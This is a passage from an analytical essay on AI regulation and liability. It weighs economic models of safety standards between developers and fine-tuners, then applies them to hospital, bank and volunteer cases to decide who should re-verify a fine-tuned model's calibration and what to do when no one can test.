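Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, add minimum safety standards. In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to $s_0$ and the fine-tuner raises it to $s_1$. If the developer receives a share $\delta$ of the revenue $r s_1$, the two companies earn

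$$U_{\mathrm{dev}} = \delta r s_1 - c_0 s_0^2 \qquad U_{\mathrm{tuner}} = (1-\delta)\, r s_1 - c_1 (s_1 - s_0)^2$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ set the cost of improving safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with $r = c_0 = c_1 = 1$ and revenue split equally.

| Minimum standard | Developer's contribution | Fine-tuner's contribution | Final safety | Developer's profit | Fine-tuner's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
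| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the fine-tuner only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the fine-tuner only | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the fine-tuner | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The weak standard in the second row lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer knows that the fine-tuner has to reach 0.49 anyway, so it stops contributing and keeps the savings. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak standard has this effect whenever the companies share revenue and their costs take this form. A strong standard for the fine-tuner alone raises safety but eliminates its profit. With suitable standards for both, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they would without regulation, when neither could rely on the other to invest that much.

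The economic model applies only loosely to calibration. It assumes that the fine-tuner builds on the developer's safety work and never undoes it, whereas tuning can destroy good calibration. It also assumes that safer products bring in more revenue, which is doubtful if buyers can't see the difference. Developers rarely publish calibration figures now, so they would have little to cut back if fine-tuners took on a duty. The model's useful lesson is that a token duty such as "document your tuning" could let everyone claim compliance without measuring anything, and that a serious duty on fine-tuners works better if developers have one too.

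Qian and colleagues examine how competition between fine-tuners affects quality. In their model, two firms tune the same provider's model and compete for customers. Demand for firm $i$ depends on its price $p_i$ and quality $q_i$ and on those of its rival $j$:

$$d_i = (1 + q_i - p_i) + \theta_q(q_i - q_j) - \theta_p(p_i - p_j)$$

The parameters $\theta_p$ and $\theta_q$ measure how strongly customers respond to differences in price and quality. If the provider's fees stay the same, stronger price competition leads fine-tuners to use less data, and stronger quality competition leads them to use more. When quality is easier to compare, consumers always gain and the provider earns more, but the fine-tuners' profits fall.

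The paper suggests why suppliers might not publish comparable calibration records voluntarily. If hospitals could compare two fracture tools by the share of high-confidence answers that were right, both suppliers would have to spend more to keep up. Hospitals may therefore have to demand the figures, or a regulator may have to require them. However, the paper doesn't model testing duties, and it assumes that more data always improves quality, which isn't true of calibration.

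### Three cases

In the third case, a volunteer fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B to sort complaints by urgency and uploads it to Hugging Face for free. An energy company downloads it and sends an automatic reply to any complaint the model marks "not urgent" with at least 0.9 confidence. If the model is overconfident, a customer who depends on electric medical equipment may report a power cut and get only the automatic reply.

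| Test | Hospital's fracture tool | Bank's mortgage reader | Volunteer's complaint sorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who caused the change? | Supplier | Bank | Volunteer |
| Who has access and data? | Supplier has the model; hospital has the model and the cases | Bank has the cases; Amazon runs the model | Energy company has both |
| Who can test most cheaply? | Supplier, using the hospital's cases | Bank | Energy company |
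| Who can correct the fault? | Supplier; hospital can change the cut-off | Bank | Energy company |
| Who exposes others to harm? | Supplier and hospital | Bank | Energy company |

The hospital and its supplier should split the duty. The supplier should test each version before delivery, including the compressed copy it ships, and fix any problems it finds. The hospital should then check a sample of its own reports, because its patients and writing style may differ from those in the supplier's test. It should also tell the supplier when doctors later find errors the tool made with high confidence. The supplier is at fault if it delivers an untested update, but the fault is mainly the hospital's if the supplier provides a valid test and the hospital uses the tool on children's reports, which the test excluded.

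The bank alone should re-verify the model's calibration. It chose the tuning data, has the mortgage files and decides which figures skip review. Amazon should return a usable confidence signal and warn the bank before changing the model, but it cannot judge whether an extracted income is right. Meta should be responsible only for its claims about the original Llama. Splitting the test between the three companies would give each a reason to wait for the others.

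Only the test of cause would place the duty on the volunteer, who changed the model's calibration but couldn't know who would use it, on which complaints or with what cut-off. If 50 companies downloaded the model for 50 purposes, the volunteer would need 50 sets of cases. A legal duty to test would mostly discourage people from sharing models. The energy company chose to let the model answer customers and profits from it, so it should test the model as if it had done the tuning itself.

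The volunteer should still name the base model, describe the training data and state whether anyone has measured calibration. For calibration, "not tested" would be enough. This changes if the volunteer publishes a false calibration figure or starts selling the model to companies for sorting complaints. A seller can ask its customers about their cases and charge for the work, so it should have the same duty as the hospital's supplier.

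### When the responsible party cannot test

Sometimes the company with the duty lacks something it needs to re-verify calibration. If privacy rules keep the hospital's reports on its own servers, the supplier can send the test software and the hospital can return only scores and labels. If Amazon doesn't provide token probabilities, the bank can use agreement among repeated answers instead. If the supplier goes out of business, the hospital can still test its copy of the model, but it should stop using the scores if it finds a fault it can't correct.

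If no one can run a valid test, the deployer shouldn't act on the scores without checking the answers. Checking every answer also produces the missing labels. A hospital that processes 1,000 reports a year, 60% of them above the cut-off, would need about eight months to collect 400 high-confidence cases. Radiologists would read every report until then, when the hospital could decide whether to rely on the scores.

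This default gives large users a strong reason to test. If the bank extracts 10,000 figures a month and 6,000 score above the cut-off, checking them at two minutes each takes 200 hours a month, while a full test takes about 39 hours of labelling. A small lender with 500 figures a month would spend only ten hours checking the 300 high-scoring ones, so it might reasonably keep checking them all and never rely on the confidence scores.
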